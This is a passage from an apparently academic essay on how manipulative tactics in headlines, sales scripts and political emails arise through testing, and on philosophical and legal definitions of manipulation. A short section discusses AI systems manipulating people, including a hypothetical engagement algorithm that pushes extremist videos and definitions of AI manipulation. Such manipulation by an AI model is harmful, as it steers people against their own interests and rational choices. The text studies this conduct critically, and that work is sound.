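Upworthy had already lost over 40% of its visitors when Facebook announced its first measure specifically against clickbait headlines in August 2014, though later accounts often say that Facebook brought the site down by penalizing clickbait. Facebook's *News Feed FYI* (2014) explained that clickbait posts got many clicks and therefore appeared higher in the feed. When Facebook surveyed users, however, they preferred headlines that helped them decide whether to read the article 80% of the time. Facebook now also looked at how long people stayed on an article after clicking, because those who came straight back had probably been disappointed.

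Upworthy's tests measured clicks by people already on its site, but its growth came mostly from people on Facebook. As long as Facebook rewarded clicks, a headline that won in the site's sidebar would probably also do well in the feed. Once Facebook counted reading time, the same test could pick a headline that reduced the site's readership, and the editors' dashboard would not have shown the problem.

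Upworthy tried to adapt. In February 2014 it introduced a measure called "attention minutes". Contently's *Why Brands Need to Pay Attention to Upworthy's Battle With Facebook* (2014) linked this measure to the fall in traffic. In March 2015 co-founder Peter Koechley apologized for having "kind of" broken the internet and promised to change. The company has since stopped testing headlines.

Replacing clicks with another measure doesn't remove the problem, because publishers can learn to satisfy the new one. For example, a site judged on reading time could put the answer at the end of the article. Fortune (2016) describes further changes to Facebook's ranking, including one against clickbait that closely resembled the change from 2014, which evidently hadn't solved the problem.

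### How much the editors planned

The curiosity gap was a planned tactic. Upworthy's writers deliberately left information out of headlines to make people click, and used the tests only to find out which headline worked best.

The effects of specific emotions are better candidates for unplanned tactics than the general appeal of negativity. Probably no one at Upworthy knew that sad words increased clicks and frightening words reduced them, since researchers who had read the literature predicted otherwise. Upworthy's later staff said they were surprised that anger didn't drive clicks. They also said they had always known that people pay more attention to bad news, but the writers don't seem to have relied on this, since their headlines contained slightly more positive words than negative ones.

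The 25-headline rule also suggests that writers had limited ability to predict which headline would win, since otherwise they would have had little reason to write so many. Sara Critchfield, Upworthy's editorial director, said of making something go viral that "this is a question for God", a remark Banerjee and Urminsky quote at the start of their study of headlines. She may have been exaggerating, but the company did put a lot of effort into finding out by experiment.

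Upworthy's headlines therefore resemble the countdown timer whose designer invents a deadline and then tests how long the countdown should be. People deliberately devised the basic trick, and clicks helped determine its exact form.

### Which features manipulate

People define "clickbait" differently. Upworthy uses the word only for headlines that promise something the story doesn't deliver, and denies ever having published any. *Te Ahorré Un Click* (2025), a study of Spanish news, defines it as deliberately omitting information to make readers curious and get them to click. Upworthy was one of the world's leading producers of headlines that fit this second definition.

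If manipulation is roughly trickery or pressure in place of reasons, many features that win clicks are not manipulative. A longer headline in full sentences is easier to understand and can tell readers more. A negative word in the headline of a negative story helps readers decide whether to read it, but becomes manipulative when it exaggerates. Hostility towards an out-group is more worrying, because even an accurate headline can mention a group that is irrelevant to the story just to provoke readers.

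Omission is the hardest case because readers of a curiosity headline can see that something is missing, and people happily buy detective novels that withhold the murderer's name. It matters whether readers need the missing information to decide whether to click. The librarian headline tells them what the story is about but withholds the ending. "You won't believe what happened next" tells them almost nothing about the story and encourages them to click before they consider whether they care.

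Readers' behavior after clicking can help distinguish headlines that attracted them from headlines that tricked them. Someone who reads the whole article probably got roughly what the headline led them to expect, while someone who leaves within seconds probably didn't. The Upworthy archive has no data on what readers did after clicking each headline, so it can't be used to tell which winning headlines were tricks.

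The harm in a typical case may be small. *The (Null) Effects of Clickbait Headlines* (2019) describes experiments that assigned people to read clickbait headlines. The researchers found no evidence that the headlines affected how much people remembered, trusted the media or disliked the other political party. A reader who clicks on a misleading headline may lose little more than a minute, but Upworthy's tests alone recorded millions of clicks.

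In the experiments in *Rethinking the Negativity Bias Online*, people who wanted credible news saw negative language in headlines as a sign that someone was trying to manipulate them, and they engaged less. The same language could be more appealing to people who wanted to be entertained. A click test might therefore eliminate wording on a serious news site that it would keep on an entertainment site.

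## Sales scripts and advertising copy refined by trial and error

Upworthy's editors could show competing headlines to thousands of readers. Before computers, sellers had much less to learn from, such as a week of customers or returned coupons. They still discovered several techniques, some of them manipulative, that psychologists later found to work.

### A script for selling cash registers

In the 1880s Joseph Crane, a wallpaper salesman from Ohio, began selling cash registers for his brother-in-law John Patterson, who ran the National Cash Register Company (NCR). On his first trip he demonstrated the machines to sixteen merchants and sold none. He later recalled that after each demonstration he noticed something he had forgotten to mention and wrote it down for the next one. The following day three of the sixteen bought. He kept revising his notes, and after ninety days he realized he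 was telling every merchant the same thing, almost word for word.

Patterson had a stenographer take down the speech and sent copies to his twelve agents. It became known as the Primer, and *John Henry Patterson (NCR owner)* (2020) reproduces part of it. Asterisks marked when the salesman should point at the machine. The salesman first sorted the merchant's daily transactions into five classes, such as cash sales and credit sales, and asked "Am I right?" The merchant had agreed to something before he heard what the register could do. Sales scripts existed before the Primer, and it may have drawn on them, since many of Patterson's agents had sold other products.

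NCR refined the setting as well as the words. It took down the clocks in its demonstration rooms after salesmen found that customers saw the time halfway through and wanted to go to lunch. The company discovered that tactic, but Crane planned his stock reply to questions he couldn't answer. He would say that this was the very reason the merchant should have a register. The merchant would usually ask why, which gave Crane a few seconds to think of something.

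Agents who memorized the Primer reportedly doubled or tripled their sales, and the company went from about 500 registers in 1885 to 15,000 in 1892. But NCR might have dominated its industry even with a mediocre script. The agents who memorized the Primer were probably the keener ones, and NCR was improving its machines and mailing out a great deal of advertising in the same years. *John H. Patterson and the Sales Strategy of the National Cash Register* (2010) adds that Patterson pressured his salesmen to rid their territories of competitors.

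### Counting coupons

Mail-order advertisers could count their results. *Scientific Advertising* (1923), by the copywriter Claude Hopkins, describes how they put a coupon in each advertisement, marked to show which advertisement it came from, and compared how many came back. Hopkins thought advertising agencies were especially good at learning from such results because they saw the returns of many clients. A method that worked for one client could then spread to others. When one method "invariably proves best", he wrote, it "becomes a fixed principle".

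Coupon counts don't depend on anyone's memory, but they are less reliable than an A/B test because nobody assigned the readers at random. If one advertisement brought in 200 coupons and another 230 from the same number of readers, chance alone would also produce a gap at least that large about one time in seven. A coupon, like a click, shows that someone responded but not whether the advertisement misled them.

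### Cialdini among the salespeople

The psychologist Robert Cialdini argued in *Influence* that people who make a living from getting others to say yes must know what works, because those who don't "soon fall away". Rhoads and Cialdini explain in *The Business of Influence* that professionals whose procedures work stay in business and teach them to their trainees, while those whose procedures fail either give them up or go out of business. The failed procedures therefore don't reach the next generation, and the strongest ones accumulate over time.

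Sales lines go through cultural selection. Some salesmen notice that a line fails and drop it, while others go broke and their lines fall out of use. The same happens when firms fail.

A salesman's success, like a firm's survival, is weak evidence that any one of his practices works, and his trainees learn his useless habits too. His success may also come from something he can't teach. One of NCR's best early agents sold largely on personality, so anyone who copied his words would have missed the main reason he sold well.

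Cialdini spent nearly three years observing such professionals from the inside. He answered newspaper advertisements for sales trainees and was trained to sell encyclopedias, vacuum cleaners, portrait photography and dance lessons. He got into advertising, public relations and fundraising agencies in similar ways, read sales manuals, and interviewed police officers who dealt with swindlers. Arizona State University lists a grant he received in 1978–79 for observing and categorizing compliance tactics, but some of the fieldwork must be older, because in 1978 he published on a trick he had first seen at a car dealership.

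From this fieldwork he could learn which techniques companies taught and how their salespeople used them. He grouped most of the thousands he found under six principles: reciprocation, consistency, social proof, authority, liking and scarcity. He couldn't learn from fieldwork alone which techniques worked, because he saw companies that were still in business and had no comparable view of those that had failed. If the failed companies had used the same techniques, the techniques would not explain why the others survived. He needed experiments to find out which techniques worked, and many experiments have studied three of them.

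### Low-balling

A car dealer offers a customer a price perhaps $400 below what competitors charge, without intending to sell at that price. The customer decides to buy, fills in forms, arranges financing and sometimes drives the car for a day. Then the salesman pretends to find an error in his calculation, or his boss refuses to lose money on the deal. The price returns to the competitors' level, and many customers buy the car anyway.

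While posing as a trainee at a Chevrolet dealership, Cialdini watched salesmen offer customers a low price and then withdraw it once they had chosen the car. He argues that people who have chosen a car think of more reasons to want it, and that these reasons remain after the low price is gone.

Michael Pallak's team tried the same sequence on Iowa households that heated with natural gas. Residents who received only advice and a request to save gas used as much as their neighbors. Others were also told that newspaper articles would name them as public-spirited citizens, and they used 12.2% less gas in the first month. A letter then told them there would be no publicity, and they saved 15.5% for the rest of the winter. When the team repeated the study in summer with air conditioning, savings rose from 27.8% before the letter to 41.6% after it.

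Cialdini favors the interpretation that the promise of publicity had kept people from seeing themselves as saving energy out of conviction. But he mentions no group that received the publicity it was promised. People may have become better at saving energy with practice, in which case the savings would have grown without the letter.

*A meta-analysis of the effectiveness of the low-ball compliance-gaining procedure* (2016) combined 23 studies with 4,733 participants and found an average correlation of 0.16 between low-balling and compliance. If about half of all participants comply, that correlation corresponds to compliance rates of roughly 58% with the technique and 42% without it. According to Burger and Caputo (2015), low-balling works best when people state their first agreement publicly and the second request is only slightly more demanding. Car dealers meet both conditions, since the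 customer has already filled in forms in front of the salesman and an extra $400 is little compared with the price of a car. Dealers may have learned this by trial and error, though they could also have guessed that the increase should be small.

### Foot-in-the-door

Some sellers start with a request so small that almost everyone agrees, then make a larger one. Cialdini quotes *American Salesman*, a trade magazine, which advised starting with a small order even if it hardly pays for the visit, because the person who signs it "is no longer a prospect—he is a customer".

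In 1966, the psychologists Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser tested whether agreeing to a small request makes people more likely to agree to a larger one. A researcher asked California homeowners to allow a large, badly lettered sign reading DRIVE CAREFULLY on their front lawns, and 17% agreed. Other homeowners had been asked about two weeks earlier to display a three-inch sign about safe driving, and 76% of them agreed to the large one. Even when the first request was to sign a petition to keep California beautiful, about half agreed to the large sign. Freedman and Fraser suggested that people who do a small favor start to see themselves as the kind of person who does such things.

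Later experiments have generally supported the technique but found much smaller effects than the original jump from 17% to 76%.

### Door-in-the-face

In the door-in-the-face technique, the requester asks for something large, is refused, and then asks for the smaller thing he wanted. The psychologist Robert Cialdini got the idea from a Boy Scout who offered him $5 circus tickets. When he declined, the boy suggested chocolate bars at $1 each, and Cialdini bought two, although he doesn't like chocolate bars.

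In the experiment that followed, published in 1975, Cialdini and his colleagues asked college students to accompany a group of juvenile delinquents on a day trip to the zoo, and 17% agreed. The researchers first asked other students to counsel a delinquent for two hours a week for at least two years. Everyone refused, but 50% then agreed to the zoo trip. The researchers thought that people felt obliged to answer the requester's concession with one of their own. The first request can't be too extreme, however, because people then stop seeing the smaller one as a concession.

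Genschow and colleagues repeated the zoo experiment in 2021 and found similar rates of agreement. The original result corresponds to a correlation of about 0.35, but the average across 78 comparisons is only 0.13. The technique tends to work better for requests to volunteer than for requests for money, so the zoo trip was a favorable case. Rhoads and Cialdini also describe a commercial test involving an insurance survey, with no purchase required. In that test, 44% of people agreed to a 15-minute survey after refusing an hour-long one, compared with 25% of those who heard only the shorter request.

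It also matters whether people do what they agreed to. In a Canadian study that Cialdini describes, 85% of volunteers recruited with this technique turned up, compared with 50% of the others. Across 39 comparisons, though, the technique's average correlation with behavior was only 0.05, too small to distinguish from zero. A seller who counts only promises could easily overrate the technique.

The averages may be too high. *The Effectiveness of the “But-you-are-free” technique* examines a related method, in which the requester reminds people that they are free to refuse. It had a medium-sized effect across 52 experiments, but the seven studies with a low risk of bias showed no clear effect. Research on the three older techniques could have similar problems.

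### Did salespeople know why it worked?

Salespeople seem to have used all three techniques before psychologists explained them. The article in *American Salesman* appeared in 1965, a year before Freedman and Fraser published their experiment. Earlier, during the Korean War, Chinese interrogators got American prisoners to write that the United States was not perfect, then to list its faults, and later to write essays about them. For door-in-the-face, Miller, Seligman and colleagues (1976) recount a comic strip in which Blondie asks Dagwood to let her keep a hat, a dress and shoes. He refuses but lets her keep the hat, which was all she had wanted.

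Most of these people understood quite a lot about what they were doing. The magazine's reason for starting small was close to the one Freedman and Fraser proposed. Blondie's trick only makes a good comic strip if readers recognize it. A car dealer may have no theory of why customers stay after the price goes up, but he knows that the first price was false and was meant to hook them, so his tactic is planned.

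A tactic from door-to-door selling is more likely to have been unplanned. The companies that trained Cialdini wanted the names of a customer's friends, because a visit goes better when the salesman can name a friend who recommended it. They taught trainees to ask for names after a customer refused to buy, but none taught them to seek the refusal. The companies may have wanted only to get something out of a lost sale, without realizing that the refusal made people more willing to give names. Cialdini reports that many people gave them, though he has no figures.

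Accidents can also produce new variants. A friend of Cialdini's who owned a jewelry store in Arizona couldn't sell some turquoise pieces, so she left a note telling her head saleswoman to halve the price. The saleswoman misread "½" as "2" and doubled it, and everything sold. The owner called Cialdini, who explained that tourists who know little about turquoise take a high price as a sign of quality. If she had raised her other prices without calling him, she would have adopted a tactic that began with a misread note, based on a single case in a crowded store at the height of the season.

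### Political emails

Campaigns that raise money by email can test their wording much more thoroughly. Mathur, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Manipulative tactics are the norm in political emails*, collected more than 300,000 emails from over 3,000 campaigns and organizations during the 2020 US election cycle. They measured six tactics for getting people to open an email. Three deceive recipients, for example by formatting the sender's name to make the message look like part of an ongoing conversation. The median active sender used these in 5% of emails. The other three, which include sensational clickbait, exploit curiosity or put pressure on recipients, and the median active sender used them in 37% of emails.

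Mathur and colleagues collected emails at different locations in the United States, which also allowed them to show that senders refined these tactics through A/B testing. The published results don't include which versions won. The openly deceptive tactics may be rarer because they do badly in tests or because many campaigns are reluctant to use them.

Widespread use of the same tactics suggests, but doesn't prove, that campaigns copy each other. They could hire the same consultants, or their own tests could lead them to the same subject lines. Mathur and colleagues did find that senders shared email addresses in violation of their privacy policies, so some of them were in contact. To trace the copying of tactics, researchers would have to establish who used a subject line first and whether later users had seen it.

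The deceptive tactics, like the false countdown timers in online shops, are almost certainly planned, since whoever makes a first message look like a reply knows that it isn't one. Blue State, an agency that works on such fundraising, writes that campaigns often use tactics like false "re:" prefixes and deadlines "by design".

### How much twenty customers can teach

Suppose a saleswoman normally sells to one customer in five, and a new line would raise this to one in four. She tries the old line on twenty customers and the new one on another twenty. The new line would sell less than the old one in more than a quarter of such trials. A new line that made no difference would outsell the old one about 42% of the time. To have a good chance of detecting the improvement, she would need about 1,100 customers for each line. At ten customers a day, testing both lines would take 220 working days.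 She would also have to keep records, because people tend to remember their successes better than ordinary refusals.

Useless lines can therefore survive for a long time, especially if they take no effort to say. The Primer told NCR's salesmen to take the best room in the best hotel and to seat the merchant with his back to the light. Either instruction may have helped, but they came as part of a package, so the company could at best compare agents who followed the Primer with agents who ignored it. It could not compare one instruction with another. Patterson also believed that there was one best way to do anything and that everyone should follow it. As more agents followed the script, the company had fewer left to compare them with. Hopkins's fixed principles carry the same risk if advertisers stop testing them.

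Even with sales figures, it can be hard to tell whether a tactic works. Cialdini cites figures from a billiard table store. In the first week, the staff showed customers the cheap tables first and encouraged them to consider better ones, and the average sale was $550. In the second week, they started with a $3,000 table and worked down, and the average was over $1,000. The difference is large, but a store probably doesn't sell many billiard tables in a week, and a few wealthy customers in the second week could account for much of it.

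A large randomized test can expose superstitions like these, but it can also detect effects as small as that of negative words in Upworthy's headlines. A door-to-door salesman would not make enough pitches in his career to tell that one line worked 2% better than another.

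## Whether manipulation requires an intention

Companies taught Cialdini to ask for friends' names after a customer refused to buy. They may not have realized that refusing made people more willing to give names. If so, it is unclear whether the companies manipulated anyone by asking at that moment. Some philosophers think manipulation requires an intention, in which case many unplanned tactics only resemble it. Others decide whether something is manipulation by looking at the influence itself, or at how it came about.

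The strictest accounts require an intention to lead someone into a mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Robert Noggle's 1996 version, in which manipulators try to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the relevant norms, for example by causing a false belief. A scammer who poses as a relative in a text message meets this condition. An Upworthy editor who kept a misleading headline because it won an A/B test may not, since the editor wanted clicks and perhaps never noticed that the headline misled anyone.

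### Intent and recklessness

Marcia Baron's requirement is weaker. In a 2014 essay on the mens rea (the criminal law term for a guilty mind) of manipulation, she argues that manipulators need only aim to get another person to do what they want and show "recklessness in the way that one goes about reaching that goal". They need not want to deceive anyone or be aware of their aim.

Kate Manne develops the point about awareness with the example of Joan, who gives extravagant presents to relatives she feels pay her too little attention. Joan doesn't consciously intend to make them feel guilty, but in Manne's telling that seems to be the purpose of the presents. Manne also suggests that people can behave manipulatively while consciously intending not to. Someone who thinks manipulation requires a conscious intention can deny that Joan manipulates her relatives.

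Baron's account covers many of the people who keep tested tactics. An editor who wants clicks and doesn't care how a headline gets them has both the aim and the recklessness. So does a manager who suspects that customers are overlooking a pre-ticked insurance box and decides not to check. The account probably doesn't cover a designer who ticked the box to save customers a click and never imagined that they would miss it, because recklessness usually means ignoring a known risk.

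Manne's extension is harder to apply to companies. People attribute a hidden motive to Joan because her behavior fits one. A design team that keeps every confusing page and drops every clear one also behaves as if it wanted to confuse customers. But A/B tests can produce the same pattern when confusing pages sell more, even if nobody on the team has that motive, conscious or unconscious.

Automated systems are a more serious problem for both accounts. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) describes a hypothetical engineer at Instagram who builds an algorithm to suggest videos and advertisements that will interest users. The algorithm measures interest by viewing time and ad clicks. After training, it shows Americans of all political views extremist videos that call for insurrection, together with advertisements for guns. Some viewers like the videos, while others are disgusted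 but can't stop watching. The engineer did not foresee this, and the algorithm presumably has no intentions, so nobody has the state of mind Baron requires.

One could still blame the engineer for carelessness, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists this as a possible basis for calling the algorithm manipulative. But even a very careful engineer might fail to foresee the result. Viewers would then see the same videos for the same reasons, and it would be odd to conclude that they weren't manipulated just because the engineer was careful.

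### Influence without a manipulator

Anne Barnhill defines manipulation as directly influencing someone's beliefs, desires or emotions so that the person falls short of the ideals for belief, desire or emotion, in ways that are typically or probably not in that person's interest. The definition includes nothing about what the influencer intends.

One of Barnhill's examples shows why this might be an advantage. Janice has booked a trip to New York, which her father Mike considers too dangerous. He spends a weekend telling her that her parents will be sick with fear, and she feels so guilty that she cancels. Mike sincerely thinks she ought to feel guilty, so he is not trying to give her an emotion he considers inappropriate. Most people would still call this a manipulative guilt trip.

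Allen Wood argues that there can be "manipulation without a manipulator". His example is advertising, considered as an institution rather than as the work of particular advertisers. He thinks it can manipulate people without deceiving them, which he finds "more appalling than reassuring".

Baron replies that it is advertisers who manipulate, not advertising. This is convincing for most individual advertisements, because somebody wants people to buy the product and often doesn't much care how the advertisement persuades them. It is less convincing for the combined effect of many advertisements. A shampoo company wants to sell shampoo, and a car company wants to sell cars. If all this advertising together makes people value possessions more than they otherwise would, no advertiser may have aimed at that effect. Baron could answer that it is a harmful side effect of many manipulative acts, not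 a further act of manipulation.

### The condition of Pepp and colleagues

Jessica Pepp, Rachel Sterken, Matthew McKeever and Eliot Michaelson argue in *Manipulative Machines* (2022) that an account of manipulation based only on influence covers far too much. In one of their cases, Jane mistakes a streak of mud for a crack, so the mud gives her a false belief without manipulating her.

In another case, Daniel has been sober for three months and has recently left a relationship built on heavy drinking. He sees a stranger who looks much like his ex-partner and suddenly longs to get drunk. The stranger hasn't manipulated him either, even though the stranger's appearance has affected his desires without engaging his judgement, and probably against his interests.

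Pepp and her colleagues exclude these cases without requiring an intention. They still hold that a manipulative feature tends to influence people in ways that bypass their rational decision-making, but they add that the feature must occur partly because of that tendency. The stranger's face doesn't look as it does because of its effect on people like Daniel, and the mud isn't on the wall or the window because it fools people. The Instagram algorithm, however, shows extremist videos partly because they keep people watching for longer than they would rationally choose to.

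A tactic can meet this condition through testing alone. Suppose a program tests the insurance box and installs the ticked version for everyone because it sells more, and it sells more because some customers overlook the tick. The box is then ticked partly because people tend to overlook ticked boxes, even if no one intended to exploit their inattention or knew it was happening.

However, not every winning tactic qualifies. A headline that won by a few lucky clicks isn't in use because of any tendency to influence readers. A headline may also have a manipulative feature but win for a different reason, such as a good joke in the same line. To show that a tactic meets the condition, an investigator has to know that it influences people in the relevant way and that this influence helped it win. The StubHub experiment comes close to showing both, since the company began showing fees late in the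 purchase across the whole site as soon as the test showed that doing so raised sales.

The condition can also treat the first use of a tactic differently from later uses, which is slightly awkward. The Arizona jewelry store doubled its turquoise prices because a saleswoman misread a note, so the high prices did not at first occur because of their effect on tourists. They would have met the condition if the owner had kept them for that reason. Two tourists could therefore pay the same inflated price for identical bracelets a week apart, and only the second could have been manipulated. Defenders of the condition can accept this, since they want to distinguish manipulation from accidents and the first sale was an accident.

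A baby's cry is a harder case. Babies probably cry as they do partly because crying made adults respond before they stopped to think. The cry therefore seems to meet the condition, and parents respond to it without much deliberation. Some biologists would call this manipulation, but most parents wouldn't. One could reply that a parent who rushes to a hungry baby is responding well to a good reason, so the cry doesn't bypass anything important. Whether the cry is manipulative then depends on what counts as bypassing someone's reasoning, which philosophers haven't settled.

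### Klenk's indifference view

The philosopher Klenk, in *(Online) Manipulation*, looks at what is missing from the manipulator's choice of method. In his definition, M aims to manipulate S if and only if:

1. M aims for S to do, think or feel something through some method, and
2. M disregards whether the method reveals to S any reasons there may be for doing, thinking or feeling it.

Someone who meets both conditions would have chosen the same method even if it had revealed no reasons. Klenk first called this carelessness but later called it indifference, because many manipulators plan carefully. They are indifferent only to whether their method helps the other person see reasons.

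In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) defines manipulation by its function rather than by anyone's intention. Influence is manipulative if it is directed at a goal and the purpose of revealing reasons doesn't explain why those means are used. A page that makes a subscription hard to cancel has the function of keeping subscribers, even if no one intended that. YouTube's "watch next" feature has the function of keeping people on the site, and it will offer an extremist video if that keeps them there, whether or not they have any reason to watch it.

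In *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation*, Klenk (2024) applies the idea to A/B tests that install the winning design automatically. The person who switches on such a test may only want more sales. Klenk thinks that if the winner is a dark pattern, this person may have acted manipulatively by not caring what kind of influence the test would select. He also argues that nobody can reliably recognize manipulation from the words alone. "You promised to give it to me!" can be part of a guilt trip or an innocent conversation, so it matters why the speaker chose those words.

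But an honest headline can also win a test. Suppose a local news site tries four headlines, and the winner is "Bus fares will rise by 10% in May". The headline is accurate, and people click because they take the bus and want to know about fares. The editor keeps it only because it got the most clicks, and would have kept "You won't believe what the council just did" if that had won.

The accounts classify this headline and some related cases as follows.

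| Case | Baron | Influence alone | Pepp and colleagues | Klenk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A streak of mud misleads Jane | No | Yes | No | No |
| An editor keeps a headline that won by misleading readers, without asking why it won | Probably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A program installs the same headline and nobody looks at it | Only if someone was reckless in setting up the program | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An editor keeps the bus fare headline only because it won | Unclear | No | No | Yes |

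Klenk can't easily avoid the last verdict by pointing out that the bus fare headline won because it gave readers a reason to click, which would make revealing reasons part of the explanation after all. He thinks a politician acts manipulatively if she uses sound arguments only because they are the most effective way to win votes, even though her arguments also work by revealing reasons. Like the politician, the editor cares only about effectiveness.

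He accepts that his definition covers a great deal, including very many sales, since sellers don't usually aim to reveal the buyer's reasons. He thinks this isn't necessarily a problem, because manipulation isn't bad by definition. Parents, for instance, often influence small children without trying to give them reasons, and he suspects this is often fine. He is more worried that all generative AI might turn out to be manipulative, which would make the word useless for separating legitimate systems from illegitimate ones.

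The reply about sales is consistent, but if the bus fare headline and "You won't believe what the council just did" are both manipulative, we need another word to say which is objectionable. Klenk's definition helps somewhat, because it covers only acting manipulatively and leaves open what it is to be manipulated. We can then say that the editor acted manipulatively but the readers of the honest headline were not manipulated. That puts the fault in the procedure, which would have selected a trick just as easily.

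A site could also have editors reject every headline that misdescribes its story and test only the rest. Concern for readers' reasons would then partly explain which headline appeared. Klenk asks whether revealing reasons plays a decisive role in the choice, so he would have to decide whether such a filter is enough. The filter would keep out the worst tricks, but an accurate headline that plays on readers' fears could still win the test.

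### Definitions for AI systems

*Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023), by Micah Carroll, Alan Chan, Henry Ashton and David Krueger, proposes that an AI system is manipulative if it acts as if it were pursuing an incentive to change a human, or another agent, intentionally and covertly. Roughly, the system has such an incentive if changing the person would improve its performance on its training objective. The words "as if" replace actual intention with behavior that looks intentional, which an observer can judge without deciding whether the system has a mind.

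Its requirement of covertness excludes many cases. Klenk describes a marketing expert, Zaire, who sees more and more advertisements for baby products as her thirtieth birthday approaches. She knows exactly how the targeting works and tries to ignore it, but begins to doubt her decision not to have children. If this is manipulation, it isn't covert. The same is true of a cancellation process that wears down customers who fully understand what the company is doing. But requiring covertness would also exclude the bus fare headline, which Klenk's definition includes.

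Tarsney's definition of manipulation in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI* does not require intention. On this definition, a statement is manipulative if it leads the people it addresses away from the choices they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. The definition supports Tarsney's proposal that AI-generated content should meet stricter standards than people ordinarily apply to each other. Because it doesn't depend on how a statement came about, a chatbot's remark that misled a customer by accident would count as manipulative. Pepp and her colleagues would exclude such a remark unless training or testing had favored remarks of that kind because they mislead.

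Tarsney's definition includes accidents. This may not matter for protecting customers, who lose the same money either way. But the definition is less useful for explaining why a system keeps producing such remarks, or for predicting whether it will produce more, because it doesn't separate accidents, which may never happen again, from remarks that raised the system's score, which probably will. Applying the definition also requires working out what people would choose under semi-ideal conditions, which is fairly easy when a price leaves out a fee and much harder when a chatbot advises someone to leave a partner.

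### Regulating effects

Effects are often easier to prove than intentions. In StubHub's experiment, showing fees late raised the chance of buying by 14.1%, which implies that at least 12% of the late-fee buyers would not have bought if they had seen the full price first (0.141 ÷ 1.141 ≈ 0.124). The experiment can't identify these buyers, but it shows that they existed, whereas the managers' intentions still have to be inferred.

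A law that requires intent also gives companies a reason not to look closely at their own tests. A manager who investigates why a page sells so well might find evidence of a trick, and could then no longer claim ignorance. If liability depends on effects instead, the same manager has a reason to investigate before a regulator does.

A workable rule can't define manipulation by its effects alone, because honest warnings and good advice also change what people do. A law has to specify which changes are objectionable, and a small company might not be able to foresee every effect of its pages.

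Article 5(1)(a) of the European Union's AI Act bans AI systems that use subliminal or "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques", as Inside Privacy's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* quotes it, "with the objective, or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour" of people. According to DLA Piper (2025), the system must also appreciably impair people's ability to make an informed decision and lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, in a way that is reasonably likely to cause significant harm to them or to others.

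The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act would have banned only techniques used "in order to" distort behavior. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* says later changes broadened the ban, and interprets it as applying even when nobody intends to manipulate. Arthur Cox's *The EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* draws the same conclusion from the ban's use of the word "effect".

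The word "purposefully" makes this less certain, because it describes the techniques, while "objective" and "effect" describe the distortion of behavior. A court could therefore decide that somebody must have chosen a manipulative technique on purpose, even if they didn't intend the distortion. The Commission's guidelines of February 2025 take a broader view. According to DLA Piper's summary of the draft, they don't require human intent to deceive, and it is enough that the system itself deploys manipulative techniques. Paul, Weiss' *European Commission Publishes Guidance on Prohibited AI Practices* says the guidelines are not binding, though courts and regulators are likely to find them persuasive. The ban took effect on February 2, 2025, and the penalties for breaking it took effect on August 2, 2025.

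On the Commission's reading, the ban could apply to an AI system that tests subscription pages by itself and selects one that traps people in payments they can't afford. A system that tests headlines in the same way would rarely cause significant harm. The ban covers only AI systems, so it would not apply to an ordinary A/B test between two pages that people designed, even if the winning page took a lot of money from customers who misunderstood it.

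## Whether copied and tested tactics acquire functions

Klenk's account of manipulation, like that of Pepp and her colleagues, assumes that a thing's history can give it a purpose nobody intended.

The philosopher Robert Cummins doubted that assumption. Ryder, Kingsbury and Williford (2013) recall his challenge in their *Introduction* to a volume of essays on Ruth Millikan: how can anything be supposed to do something unless somebody made it for that purpose? If nothing can, a headline or checkout page has only the functions its makers intended, whatever else it does. Millikan's theory of functions offers an answer, and she meant it to cover customs, words and tools as well as organs such as hearts.

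### Copies, families and functions

Millikan's theory, published in 1984 in *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories*, starts from copying. *Meaning naturalised* (2019), a teaching handout on the book, lists three conditions for calling B a reproduction of A. A and B must share properties, a law rather than coincidence must explain why they do, and the causation must run from A to B. Roughly, if A had been different in some respect, B would have been different in the same way. A photocopy reproduces the words of a letter but not its paper, because changing the letter's paper would not change the paper of the copy.

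Items that get a shared feature by copying from the same model, directly or through a chain of copies, form a first-order reproductively established family. Uses of a word and performances of a folk song are examples. Hearts don't form one, because a child's heart isn't copied from a parent's. If a surgeon alters a mother's heart, the change doesn't appear in the hearts of children she has later. But the genes that build hearts are copies of earlier genes, and building hearts is one of their functions. When members of a copied family produce similar items in the normal way, as part of their function, those items form a higher-order family.

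Members of both kinds of family can have direct proper functions. Under the rough definition in Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989), an item has F as a direct proper function if it is a copy of earlier items that did F partly because of the copied properties, and if it exists because they did F. Millikan's *Pushmi-pullyu Representations* (1995) defines a type's function more briefly as "what it has been doing to account for its continued reproduction".

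In *Biofunctions*, Millikan points out that the rough definition would also fit the stages of any natural cycle, such as rain filling the lakes from which the next clouds form. Her full definition therefore requires that a lineage survived because its distinguishing traits correlated with the effect. A correlation requires comparison with cases that lack the trait, so the trait must have won out over actual competitors.

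Derived proper functions belong to things that a device produces to do its own job. If chameleons change color to hide, their skin has the job of matching whatever they sit on. On a patterned carpet, the skin may produce a pattern that no chameleon has ever had. The pattern has no ancestors, so it has no direct function, but it has the derived function of hiding the chameleon on that carpet. Roloff's *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* adds the restriction that a product takes over only the jobs its producer does by means of that product. Testing software may have the jobs of raising sales and logging errors, but the page it selects takes over only the job of raising sales.

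Intentions also give things derived functions. In Millikan's theory, people have evolved mechanisms for forming intentions and carrying them out, and an intention has the function of bringing about what the person intends. If somebody writes a headline to get clicks, getting clicks is a derived function of that headline, even if no one has written one like it before.

On this theory, a thing can have a function that it fails to perform most of the time. Millikan notes that the typical mating display may not attract a mate. Similarly, the average Upworthy headline got a click in fewer than 2 of every 100 views, but getting clicks can still be its function. By "proper" Millikan means only that the function is a thing's own, so having the function of misleading people would not make a tactic any more acceptable.

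Millikan offers this as a theory of what functions are, comparable to the discovery that water is H2O, and not as a description of what people have in mind when they use the word. She accepts a consequence that many find strange, which is that if random molecules happened to form an exact double of you, the double's heart would have no function because it would have no history. Similarly, if two sites ran the same headline, but one writer had copied its form from an earlier winner and the other had made it up independently, only the first headline would have a direct function.

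### Functions without a history

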